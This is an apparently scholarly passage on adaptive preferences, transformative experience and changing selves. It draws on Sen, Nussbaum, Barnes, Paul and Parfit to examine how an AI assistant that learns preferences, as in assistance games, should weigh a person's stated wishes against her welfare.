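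The percentages do not by themselves show that the widows were wrong about their health. Bengali women often married older men, so the widows may have included more young people than the widowers did. Recent evidence on widowhood in India is mixed. Bloom (2025) found that in 2017–18 more widows than widowers had several chronic illnesses, had disabilities and lacked financial support. *Widow and Widower Mortality in India*, by Hossain, Reed and colleagues, used data on people first interviewed in 2004–05 and found that at ages 25 to 59, widows' risk of death relative to married women was slightly lower than widowers' risk relative to married men. That result compares widowed people with married people of the same sex, so it does not show whether widows or widowers are healthier. Neither study describes Bengal in 1944.

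The survey questions were about health, not preferences. A widow who called her health good may have misjudged it, compared herself with other widows, or thought it improper to complain, while still wanting to be well as much as any widower did. The answers are therefore a good reason to distrust self-reports as a measure of welfare, but they are weaker evidence that the widows' desires had changed.

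Some anthropologists have questioned whether the idea of personal welfare applies at all in some traditional societies. They observed that a woman in rural India may find a question about her own welfare unintelligible, or answer it by describing how her family is doing. Sen replies that such perceptions vary and can change quickly, for instance when women take paid work outside the home. He adds that hunger and disease harm people whether or not they have views about their welfare. Death rates don't depend on anyone's perceptions either. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women alive if its ratio of women to men had matched the African average.

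He also thinks that such perceptions help sustain inequality by making the deprived person an "implicit accomplice" in it. He treats a household as a bargain in which members gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains, and he expects a member who gives less weight to her own well-being to get a worse deal. This can happen in John Nash's model of bargaining, where two people settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains, compared with having no agreement. Suppose a couple have 12 units of food to divide and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If each cares only about his or her own share, they take 6 units each, for a product of 36. Now suppose the wife counts each unit her husband eats as worth a third of a unit to her, while he still counts only his own. An equal split is then worth 6 to him and 8 to her, for a product of 48. The product is highest,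 at 54, when he takes 9 units and she takes 3, which is worth 9 to him and 6 to her. An assistant that applied this rule to what each of them wants would therefore give her a quarter of the food.

The wife may not be mistaken, since people have goals besides their own well-being. Sen therefore separates a person's well-being from her agency, which includes her success in pursuing whatever she values. If she wants her husband to eat well, she succeeds as an agent when he does, even if she goes hungry. This is a problem for the authority assumption even when nobody's preferences have adapted. The reward function in an assistance game covers everything the human cares about, so satisfying it can serve her aims without being good *for* her.

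### Nussbaum's village

Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Their village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation before the government ran a programme to make them more aware of it, and had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." A planner who measured success by satisfied wants would have had to count much of the programme's effect as a loss, because it gave the women many new wants that were still unmet.

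Someone who trusts preferences could say that the women may always have preferred to be well fed and free of disease, and that the programme told them what was wrong and what they could do about it. On this reading they resemble the fox who is mistaken about the grapes, and their underlying desires never adapted. This is plausible for hygiene, since a woman who learns that flies carry disease doesn't need new values to want fewer of them on her food. It is less plausible for Jayamma, a labourer in another of Nussbaum's cases. The brick kiln where she worked paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She knew this, but she didn't think it was wrong and spent no energy wishing for anything else. Nussbaum thinks that women in such positions have to learn both that their situation is bad and that they have a right to a better one.

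Nussbaum does not think that adapting is bad in itself, and she criticises Elster for suggesting that it is. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off without it. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes fit the pattern of the fox and the grapes just as Jayamma's acceptance does. Nussbaum thinks the difference lies in what the person has given up, since people have a right to fair treatment at work but not to be opera stars. The critic of adaptation therefore needs a theory of which goods people are entitled to. Nussbaum offers a list of central capabilities, things a person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and being safe from violence.

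### In defence of adapting

If the content of a preference is what matters, many adaptive preferences may be harmless or even wise. Breakey defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, in which a person loses a desire because keeping it, in her circumstances, makes her unhappy. He names it after the Stoics and Epicureans, who held that happiness depends on having desires one can fulfil. The change may be deliberate or largely unconscious. A desire she cannot fulfil brings anxiety and then disappointment. The wanting can itself be unpleasant, and pursuing the impossible takes time and effort from things she could have.

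Breakey separates this from resignation, in which someone still has the desire but has learned that nothing she does will help or that her wishes do not count. The two call for opposite treatment, though an observer may see the same inactivity in both. A resigned woman would benefit by her own standards if someone gave her what she no longer asks for. Breakey also thinks resignation may help identify real needs. If people cannot adapt to a condition such as powerlessness and become helpless instead, that is some evidence that control over one's life is more than a preference.

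He also argues that a preference with a bad history can still deserve respect. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game and would feel its loss deeply. Stopping her from playing would harm her, whatever one thinks of her parents.

Donald Bruckner defends a similar view in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). As Breakey reports his test, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she acquired it without reflecting. Amy's love of tennis would pass. Jayamma's acceptance of her wages might pass too, because she would judge the wages by the values and expectations her life had given her. The test shows whether a preference fits the rest of a person's outlook, but deprivation can shape the whole outlook.

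In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), the philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that whether a preference is adaptive makes no difference to its importance. When an adaptive preference seems to be a poor guide to a person's good, he thinks other features explain this, and those features would be just as damaging in a preference that wasn't adaptive. Two women might both prefer village life to city life, one because she grew used to the village when she could never leave, while the other was free to leave and never wanted to. If they know the same facts and care about village life equally deeply, it is hard to see why staying should benefit only the second.

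Elster would answer that the first woman's preference is not autonomous because of how she came to have it, but this leaves open whether getting what she wants is good for her. Dorsey's position is stronger on benefit than on justice, since the first woman may have a complaint against whoever kept her in the village even if she is now happy there. A history of narrow options would still be a useful warning sign, because people with few options often lack information as well.

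### Disability and the judgement of outsiders

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes shows how a preference can be wrongly dismissed as adaptive in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say that they value their lives as they are and would not choose to be rid of their disability. One reply is that they have merely adapted to a misfortune. Barnes objects that the same reasoning would allow someone to dismiss a gay person who lives among hostile neighbours and says that she would not choose to be straight. Most philosophers would reject that conclusion. If they accept the reasoning about disability, Barnes argues, they must already believe that disability makes a life worse, and so they assume an answer to the question on which disabled people are giving evidence.

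If a listener already believes that disability makes a person's life bad, nothing a disabled person says about her own life can count against his belief. He takes her saying that it is bad as proof of the harm, and her saying that it is good as proof that she has adapted. When his belief is a prejudice, the theory of adaptive preferences gives him a respectable reason to ignore the people who know most about the matter.

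Outsiders are often poor judges of how well an adapted person's life is going. In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues asked emergency-care staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 per cent of a comparison group with such injuries said they were. Only 17 per cent of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86 per cent of the injured group reported one. The gap alone does not prove the staff wrong, because the injured respondents may have been using a different scale from healthy people or putting on a brave face.

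Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues reduced this difficulty in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005). They gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people handheld computers that prompted them at random moments over a week to record their mood. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy group, although healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would feel much worse. The patients also overestimated how much happier they would have been if they had never fallen ill.

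These patients and Sen's widows both reported being better off than outsiders would have expected, but it can be reasonable to believe one group and not the other. Repeated records of mood support what the patients said about how they felt. Those records do not show that kidney failure is harmless, and the patients could still want a transplant without contradicting themselves. Doubt about the widows' reports depends on evidence of poor nutrition and illness, which bears directly on what they were asked to assess. Barnes's argument allows the use of independent evidence of this kind. It is an objection to assuming the harm first and then discounting whatever the person says about it.

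### One case under different accounts of welfare

Much of this disagreement comes from different accounts of what welfare is. Suppose Kavita lives in a village like the one Nussbaum visited. Water from the well makes her ill about ten days a year. An assistant can afford to give her either a water filter or a radio. She asks for the radio and says the well is fine.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasant experiences outweigh its unpleasant ones. A hedonist would compare ten days of sickness with a year's enjoyment of the radio. Kavita's remark about the well is only evidence of how she feels, and she may be miserable when she is ill without thinking of the illness as a problem. But if she has got so used to the illness that it no longer distresses her, the hedonist has little reason to object unless the illness shortens her life.

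On desire-based accounts, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the simplest version, the radio is better for Kavita. But she also wants to avoid being ill, and if she does not know that the well is the cause, the filter serves that desire better than anything she has asked for. Informed-desire accounts count what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. This corrects for her ignorance, but it gives no grounds for criticising her preference if she knows about the water and still wants the radio more.

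Objective-list accounts hold that some things, such as health and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. On these accounts, the filter is better for Kavita in both situations. But most lists also include enjoyment and some control over one's own life, so she still loses something good if she is given the filter instead of the radio she asked for.

| Account of welfare | If Kavita doesn't know the water harms her | If she knows and still prefers the radio |
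|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | whichever gives the better balance of experience | the same |
| Actual desire | radio, unless her wish to stay well is stronger | radio |
| Informed desire | filter, if she would want it once she knew | radio |
| Objective list | filter, in most versions | filter, at some cost to her control |

An assistant that infers one utility function from behaviour is closest to the second row, or to the third if it also models Kavita's mistaken beliefs. Under either row, it has no grounds to criticise a preference that she holds with full information.

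Desire-based accounts also have trouble explaining why the assistant should change the world rather than Kavita's desires. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* examines this problem for preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that satisfies preferences most. One can make a preference match the world by changing either of them. Sometimes changing the preference seems right. If your daughter longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, you might encourage her interest in painting.

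A hypothetical machine deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will desperately want it to be even. Everyone connected to the machine would have perfectly satisfied preferences, so the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being implies that we should connect everyone. Appealing to people's higher-order preferences against such interference does not avoid this conclusion, because the machine can change those preferences first.

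Zinke considers a rule that would avoid this result: satisfy the preferences people already have, and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. The rule is sensible, but she finds no reason for it within preference utilitarianism. The natural reasons concern autonomy or a person's identity, and the theory gives neither any value of its own. An assistance game builds in a similar priority by scoring every outcome with the θ drawn at random at the start. If θ can't change, the machine gains nothing by trying to alter it. That protects Kavita from a machine that would change her instead of helping her, but the protection comes from the model's design and can't be justified by preference satisfaction.

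### Paternalism and deliberation

Anyone who gives Kavita the filter against her wishes can be accused of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for her own good. Nussbaum takes this objection seriously, because critics often accuse feminists of telling real women what is good for them. Part of her reply is that governments should aim at capability and leave people free to decide what to do with it. In Kavita's case, that means making sure she can get clean water without making her drink it. Nussbaum also notes that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back.

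Both replies have limits. Offering an option is not neutral when resources are scarce, because Kavita must give up the radio to get the filter. And if people adapt to what they have, their later approval of a change is weak evidence for it, because they might have come to approve of a different change too. Nussbaum's list is also meant to guide basic political principles, such as constitutional guarantees, which citizens can debate and amend. It does not give an assistant similar authority over one person's household spending.

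The philosopher Serene Khader keeps a standard of flourishing but uses it to start a conversation with the person. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) identifies the preferences that should concern development workers by three features: they conflict with a person's basic flourishing, they were formed in conditions that were bad for it, and we can expect the person to change them in better conditions. Because the last feature is a prediction, the diagnosis can turn out to be wrong. A worker who suspects that a woman has such a preference should discuss it with her, find out what she is trying to achieve, and work out with her what would improve her life. The suspicion does not entitle the worker to replace her judgement with his own.

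Khader stresses that people who seem to accept deprivation may be making the best of bad options. The wife who takes 3 units of food out of 12 may value her health highly but need her husband's goodwill even more. In that case she needs better options, and trying to change her values would not address the problem. A conversation can reveal her reasons, which a record of who ate what does not show.

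Barnes's worry still applies to the standard of basic flourishing, because a prejudiced person could define it so that disability counts as a defect. Khader's approach is less vulnerable to this than a fixed list that outsiders apply on their own, since the person concerned can object to the standard as well as to how it is applied. But objecting helps only if the other party listens, and a development worker usually has money and status that the woman lacks.

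### What an assistant could do for Kavita

An assistant that defers to a person's requests may serve her badly without ever finding out. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses: Kavita would value clean water if she could get it, or she would not care. As long as the well is her only source, both hypotheses predict that she will use it every day, so after a thousand days of observation the probabilities are still 0.5. If the assistant keeps buying what she asks for, it may never see her choose when clean water is available, and so may never learn whether she would value it.

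The assistant could lend her a filter for a week. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and she would use the filter with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second, then seeing her use it raises the probability of the first to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. But a week of clean water may also change what she wants, in which case her behaviour partly reflects a preference that the trial created. Even perfect knowledge of her preferences would not settle whether the assistant should give her a filter she knowingly ranks below a radio. To override her, it would need a standard of welfare that doesn't come from her behaviour, and whoever supplied that standard would be making the kind of judgement Barnes distrusts.

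Khader's approach suggests that the assistant should explain what the water does, ask what Kavita hopes for and leave the decision with her. An assistance game can represent part of this, since her answers are evidence about θ and correct information may change which option serves θ best. It cannot represent a conversation that properly changes θ itself. Suppose Kavita always knew that the water made her ill, but came to think that her health deserved more of the family's money. A machine still using her old utility function would rate the filter a poor purchase.

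## Transformative experience: choosing what one cannot yet value

Kavita has been both ill and well, so she knows roughly what a year of clean water would be like. Other choices lead to lives unlike anything the chooser has known. An assistant that serves the chooser's utility function here relies on the availability assumption, that the function already ranks outcomes the chooser has not lived through. L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is the main challenge to that assumption.

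### A fruit, a vampire and a child

Paul is most interested in experiences that are both epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can learn what they are like only by having them, and personally transformative, meaning that they change the person's core preferences or values.

A first taste of durian, the fruit Russell had avoided, is usually only epistemically transformative. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats one description Paul collected, that it smells like dead rats, but a newcomer cannot learn from such reports how durian tastes or whether she will like it. She learns both by tasting it, and her other preferences stay the same.

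Paul's book opens with an invented case at the other extreme, in which you can become a vampire. Those who have done so say they love it. But no human knows what being a vampire is like, and a vampire no longer cares about human things.

Becoming a parent is Paul's main real-life example, and the most disputed. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that nothing in a childless person's past resembles seeing and touching her own newborn, with the exhaustion and emotion that go with it. She thinks the experience also replaces some core preferences for most people. She accepts that it leaves some parents much as they were, but says they could not have known this beforehand.

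She illustrates the kind of ignorance she means with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour while living in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she cannot tell whether the sight will delight or terrify her. Even if someone told her it would bring joy, she would not know how intense that joy would be.

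### Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had reached part of this position earlier. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In a small decision, such as a shopper's choice between identical boxes of corn flakes, deliberation would be pointless, so the shopper just picks one (Oxford University Press, 2021). Decision theory applies to medium decisions, in which people weigh the considerations for each option. People make big decisions knowing that the choice will change them and cannot be undone, and the life they rejected continues to matter to them.

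Ullmann-Margalit called this opting. A German summary titled *Opting* describes a paper from the mid-1980s in which she contrasted it with converting and drifting. A person who drifts takes small steps without noticing that they commit her to a different life. Love often works this way, since neither the first coffee nor the first dinner transforms anyone. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, add that people do not choose many of the experiences that transform them, such as serious illness, war and forced migration. Even a couple who want a child can only decide to try for one.

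Ullmann-Margalit worries mainly about stability. As Marcus Arvan explains in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), she holds that a big decision changes the desires a person reasons from, so the person has no stable utility function for decision theory to use. Paul raises a further difficulty that would remain even if the person's desires never changed.

### The missing number

Paul's argument runs as follows:

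1. To choose rationally between options, a person must be able to give their outcomes at least approximate values.
2. When people decide in the usual way whether to become parents, the value of each outcome depends largely on what it will be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what an epistemically transformative outcome will be like for her until she has lived through it.
4. She therefore cannot give that outcome even an approximate value beforehand, and the standard calculation lacks an input.

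The last step also assumes that a person can learn the value of such an outcome only by knowing what it is like. Several of the objections below are to this assumption.

Suppose Dana is deciding whether to have a child. She expects that life without a child would be much like her present life, which she values at 10 (the numbers here are invented). She can also estimate how a child would affect her savings, her career and her parents' happiness, and she values these effects at −4 in total.

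| Option | What the life will be like for her | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | ? | −4 | ? |
| Stay childless | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Dana should have the child if the missing number is above 14 and not if it is below, so she only needs to know which. Paul claims that she cannot know even this. The gap therefore undermines a decision to stay childless as much as a decision to have a child, if she bases it on what she thinks parenthood would be like. She might guess correctly, but Paul does not count a lucky guess as a rational estimate.

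Rules for choosing without probabilities do not help. The maximin rule, for example, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but Dana needs to know the outcomes' values to identify the worst one. Listing the possibilities as "parenthood is wonderful" and "parenthood is awful" is not enough either. Paul makes this point about Vegemite, an Australian spread that a visitor may find delicious or disgusting. The visitor also needs to know how delicious or disgusting she would find it, and in Paul's view she can learn this only by tasting it.

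Dana could decide on some other basis. People once had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm. Paul does not call such reasons irrational, but she thinks the experience of parenthood could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else in the table. The −4 would hardly matter if the missing number were 100 or −100.

Some decision theorists reject the demand for values. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, explains that Paul treats utilities as real mental states that a person consults when she deliberates. On the older view, which the first section of this reference used to define a utility function, utilities only represent preferences the person already has. If Dana prefers to have a child, and her preferences are consistent, she has a utility function with no gap in it. But the utility an assistant would infer from her choices reflects what she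 prefers now, without knowing what parenthood is like, so it is poor evidence of how parenthood would go for her.

### Similar experiences and imagination

Elizabeth Harman denies that parenthood is as unknowable as Paul says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports her examples of people who have some idea of it beforehand, such as someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Krishnamurthy adds babysitting and raising a cat. Sharadin points out that many people already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money.

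Paul replies that babysitting teaches someone how to hold a baby but does not produce the hormonal changes or the attachment that come with having one's own child. If Harman's earlier experience was close enough to parenthood, Paul says, the transformation had already happened and having a child was not transformative for her. This reply preserves the definition of transformative experience but weakens the argument about parents, because whether parenthood is transformative now depends on each person's history. The argument may not apply to an eldest daughter who raised three brothers.

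Other critics think that people can use imagination to learn what an experience is like before having it. Kind argues that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining an evening's babysitting, and that a skilled person can work up from babysitting to parenthood. Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations. For example, most people have never noticed that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, though they could have worked this out without a giraffe's experience. She adds that people overrate their imaginations and so reject good testimony, as when a family does not believe a depressed relative's account of depression.

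Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, accepts that imagination can improve but doubts that it can improve enough. She imagines telling a veteran that you know what fighting in Vietnam was like because you have seen a graphic film about it. The veteran would rightly object. But the objection shows only that the film left something out, and a young man deciding whether to enlist may not need to know what that was. Similarly, Dana only has to know whether a number is above 14. Arvan describes such partial understanding as a "silver standard" that may be good enough for a rational choice. This is least plausible for someone who would gain an entirely new sense, such as sight or hearing, because nothing in her past is close to it.

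Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. That counts against the idea that transformative outcomes are a special source of error. But people could be equally bad at both, and healthy people, as the previous section described, badly misjudged what life on dialysis would feel like.

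### Knowing the value without knowing what it is like

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue against the assumption that a person can learn an outcome's value only by knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. Looking seems rational, even for someone with no idea what she will see.

Paul answers that this person is not choosing based on what the experience is like, and that in a decision as personal as parenthood the chooser should assign the value herself. Her 2015 article allows that you could do the calculation if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and reported the values, though she sets this aside as science fiction. By 2019 she also grants that expert advice "solves the value gap problem". An expert can tell a man who has been blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour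 if he gains sight, but this does not teach him what green looks like. So the missing value is knowable in principle, and Paul's remaining objection is to choosing by a value one does not understand.

McKinnon describes a case in which the chooser needs very little information about the unknown outcome. Before a gender transition, many trans people are severely depressed and at risk of suicide. Someone in that position may not know what life after transition will be like, but she knows that her present life is unbearable. If we change Dana's 10 to −30, the unknown number only has to exceed −26. The argument still requires some assurance that the unknown life is not even worse, and other people's reports are the obvious source. Paul replies, as with the box, that the person is not choosing on the basis of what the new life will be like. That is true, but it is hard to see why it should count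 against the choice.

Another objection is that what an outcome is like matters less than Paul supposes. Campbell argues that people usually base big decisions on their values, and a study by Reuter and Messerli (2018) suggested that what an outcome would be like plays only a minor role. Paul can reply that an unknown value might still outweigh the known ones, and Villiger defends her on this point. Even so, people who decide mainly by their commitments have a reason for their choice that does not depend on the unknown value.

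Paul proposes choosing for the sake of discovery. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* explains that a prospective parent should ask whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like. Critics reply that if an unknown value can swamp the known ones, it can swamp the value of discovery too. The proposal also gives little help to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as joining the army and having a child, since both would bring discovery.

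### Probabilities drawn from other people's lives

The most detailed attempt to fill the gap treats the missing value as an ordinary uncertainty. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew (2015) imagines being offered a bet on a coin toss. He wins a piece of toast with Vegemite, which he has never eaten, if the coin lands heads, and loses £1 if it lands tails. He does not know how much he would value the toast, but he can list possible values and give each a probability. He treats his own utility function as another unknown fact about the world, like how the coin will land. He does not have to imagine the taste, since the list contains only numbers.

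For parenthood, the probabilities could come from a survey. Pettigrew supposes that 70 per cent of a random sample from a population he belongs to give parenthood a high utility and 30 per cent a low one. If Dana belongs to such a population, and high means 20 and low means 2, her missing number has an expected value of

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 = 14.6.

After subtracting 4 for the other effects, having a child is worth 10.6, slightly more than the 10 for staying childless.

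The calculation assumes that other people's 20 means the same as Dana's 20. Since the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, a survey cannot simply copy numbers from one person to another. Arvan reports an objection of this kind from Isaacs, who argues that Pettigrew's method averages across different utility functions, an operation with no mathematical definition. A survey could ask parents to compare parenthood with things Dana does know, such as a year's salary or the loss of a close friendship. This would anchor the scale if she and the parents valued those things alike, but having children may have changed how much the parents value money and friends.

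The parents' reports might also mislead. Harman (2015), in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony*, considers the worry that parents are glad their children exist and infer that their own lives are better for it. This inference is mistaken because one can reasonably be glad that a child exists even if one's own life is worse as a result. Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to trust what people say about the value of their lives.

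Sarah Moss raises a different problem. Suppose half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous. A pregnant woman might conclude that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it miraculous. But if only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural, an injection that relieves pain, describe it that way, the 50 per cent figure does not apply to a woman who will decline one. Moss calls this smaller group an alternative reference class. She argues that a woman who cannot rule out belonging to it does not *know* that her chance is 50 per cent. Parents may differ in ways nobody has yet linked to how they find parenthood, so someone in Dana's position can seldom rule out that she is exceptional.

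This could reverse Dana's decision. If only 40 per cent of people with her temperament value parenthood at 20 and the rest value it at 2, the missing number has an expected value of 9.2, so having a child is worth 5.2 overall.

Moss's argument shows that a person may lack knowledge of the probability, but a rational choice may not require such knowledge. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, rejects her reply, which depends on the principle that people should act only on what they know. In the childbirth example, suppose a fifth of women decline the epidural. The rate among the others must then be 60 per cent, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50. A woman who thinks she is as likely to decline as to accept can use

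0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

She does not know what her chance will turn out to be, but 0.35 is a reasonable figure to act on. Doctors routinely treat patients on this kind of evidence. Moss's point is more troubling when nobody has identified the relevant difference, because then there is no calculation to correct.

### An assistant with millions of records

In 2015 Paul thought the statistics were too crude to guide an individual. She divided both parents and childless people into lucky and unlucky, according to whether their choice had made their lives better than the alternative would have. The research she cited gave little evidence that lucky parents greatly outnumbered unlucky ones, and it could not predict which group a particular person would join. She suspected that more data would help only up to a point. An AI assistant with detailed records of millions of lives would test that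 suspicion.

Such an assistant could do much better than a survey. It could look for people who resemble Dana in age, health, temperament, work and family history, which would address many of Moss's alternative reference classes. But each yes-or-no trait doubles the number of groups. Twenty traits divide people into about a million groups, so ten million records would provide roughly ten people per group on average. Thirty traits make about a billion groups, most of which would be empty. The assistant would then have to estimate Dana's response from people who differ from her in some respects, and its accuracy would depend on whether it had learned which differences matter.

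Paul's lucky parents are those whose lives are better than their own lives would have been without children, and however many records we collect, none will contain both lives. People who expect to enjoy parenthood are also more likely to become parents. If their expectations are even partly right, the average parent's satisfaction overstates what someone as doubtful as Dana would feel. Researchers can reduce this bias by studying cases where chance played a large part, such as unplanned pregnancies or failed fertility treatments. They would still learn only the averages for those groups, and would have to work out how far Dana resembles them.

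An accurate prediction that someone will be satisfied with a choice might also be poor evidence that she should make it. Paul observes that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. An assistant could predict this contentment with near certainty, but it would be a terrible reason to have the operation. The satisfied vampires are a less obvious example of the same problem, because becoming a vampire makes someone approve of being one. Trying a durian leaves the taster's other preferences the same, so a prediction that she will like it is much better evidence that she should try it.

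The assistant could therefore often give Dana a reasonable estimate of the probability that the missing number is above 14, if she accepts her later self's valuation as the right one for the table. It could not tell her what parenthood is like, or determine from its data whether she should accept that valuation.

### Authentic choice and the illusion of opting

Paul's remaining objection to the statistical answer is that it makes a choice inauthentic. In her 2014 book she says that people want to choose in a way that is true to themselves, after assessing their preferences from their own point of view. Her example is Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but stays childless because, according to the data, this will maximise her utility. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings play no part in the decision.

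Pettigrew replies that a person who uses statistics properly consults them only to find out about himself. This is different from deferring to the majority, or from obeying a moral code or a social group whose values he does not share. If he learned that the people in the survey had tastes quite unlike his in every other respect, he would stop relying on it. This is a good but limited answer to the case of Sally. Her lifelong wish for a child is itself evidence about how she would respond to having one, so a sensible calculation would include it.

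In her later account, Paul bases authenticity less on foreseeing what an experience will be like and more on deciding whom to become. Someone who authentically chooses parenthood accepts that she will discover a new self. Another person may authentically refuse it to remain who she is, even if she believes the experts who say she would be happier as a parent, and Paul holds that she makes no mistake. On this account, a person can read the statistics and still choose authentically, but not if she lets an assistant choose whichever life has the highest predicted satisfaction.

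Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies similar ideas to AI systems that advise people on careers, education and other lasting commitments. Ji accepts that estimates of admission chances, employability or health can be useful, but argues that no forecast can tell someone what her new life will mean to her once it has changed her. When a system presents one path as the best, it can make a question about what sort of life to lead look like a question about odds. The person seems to be opting, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, but is really drifting along the path the system ranked first.

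One of Ji's examples is a student who picks computer science because AI has made the degree look valuable, while AI is also reorganising the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. Ji proposes a duty of "existential honesty", under which a system should state what it cannot know, which values its recommendation assumes and which alternatives it makes harder to see. Confidence intervals are not enough, because a system can report its uncertainty about a score without mentioning that the person may later reject what the score measures.

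Ji's paper is a philosophical argument and does not measure how often people drift in this way. It also does not refute Pettigrew, because a well-founded probability is still evidence even when it has limits. Its best point is about how an assistant should present that evidence. If an assistant tells Dana only that having a child scores 10.6 and staying childless scores 10, it hides its decision to use the valuations of people who are already parents. Telling her that 70 per cent of similar people came to value parenthood highly, and that many of them also changed their minds about what matters, would give her the same evidence and let her decide whether to use those valuations. Ji thinks people with few other advisers are the most likely to treat a recommendation as a complete picture of their future, so they would benefit most.

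### How far the availability assumption fails

In the basic assistance game, the human sees the reward parameter θ before play begins. Paul's argument gives good reason to reject this assumption for epistemically transformative outcomes. The error has practical consequences even in small choices. Suppose Ines has never tasted durian, and her household robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to her liking it. The robot assumes, as it did with coffee and tea, that she makes the choice that suits her taste nine times in ten. When she refuses a slice, the probability falls to 0.1. After a third refusal it is 1 in 730, and the robot stops offering. But Ines was only guessing. If she would have refused just as often whether or not she would like durian, her refusals carry no information about her taste, and the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

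A model in which Ines discovers θ by trying things, like the assistive multi-armed bandit, avoids this mistake. The robot can treat her refusal of durian as evidence of what she expects, use other people's reactions to estimate whether she would like it, and suggest a small taste. As Russell thought, there is already a fact about whether she would like durian, even though she hasn't tried it. She can also have a consistent preference about whether to try it, because she can treat the first bite as a gamble.

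That repair works less well for parenthood. Nobody can have a child for a week as a trial, so Dana and her assistant must rely on imagination and on other people's lives. For someone whose values would survive the change, these sources might still give a usable estimate of a number already fixed by who she is. In that case, Paul's argument shows that the number is hard to learn, and the critics are right that this need not make the choice irrational.

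There may be no such number to estimate for the vampire, or for any parent whom the experience changes as deeply. A perfect predictor could tell us how Dana now values being a parent and how she would value it afterwards. If the two answers differ, the assistance game still allows only one θ.

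## Choosing for a person whose preferences will change

Dana would currently rather stay childless. If she has a child, she will come to rank parenthood far higher, and if she doesn't, her present ranking will last. Even if she could predict this perfectly, she, or an assistant acting for her, would still have to decide which of these preferences should settle whether she has a child.

### Parfit's young Russian

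In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century who stands to inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document that will hand over the land automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and she promises never to do so, even if he asks. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he tells her that if he loses his ideals she should "think that I cease to exist". He does lose them, and when the inheritance comes he asks her to revoke the document.

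Parfit thinks she should refuse. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains why this is puzzling. Someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it, so the husband should be able to release his wife. Parfit argues that the middle-aged man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one who received the promise, so he cannot cancel it, just as a son cannot cancel a promise his father made to his mother.

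The example may be persuasive partly because we sympathise with the peasants. Suppose instead that a young aristocrat makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, and in middle age his tenants' suffering turns him into a socialist. The claim that she must hold him to his earlier ideals is now much harder to believe. If our judgement changes with the ideals, we are partly judging which ideals are better, which an assistant that only learns preferences cannot do.

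If the older man is someone else, as Parfit's explanation implies, he can't release the wife, but the younger man also had no obvious right to give away another person's inheritance. Families face a real version of this problem when a person with dementia no longer wants what she asked for in an advance directive, a document she signed while well to govern her later care. The law does not regard her as competent to change it, so other people must choose between her earlier and present wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if dementia has made her a different person, enforcing the directive is like binding her to a stranger's wishes.

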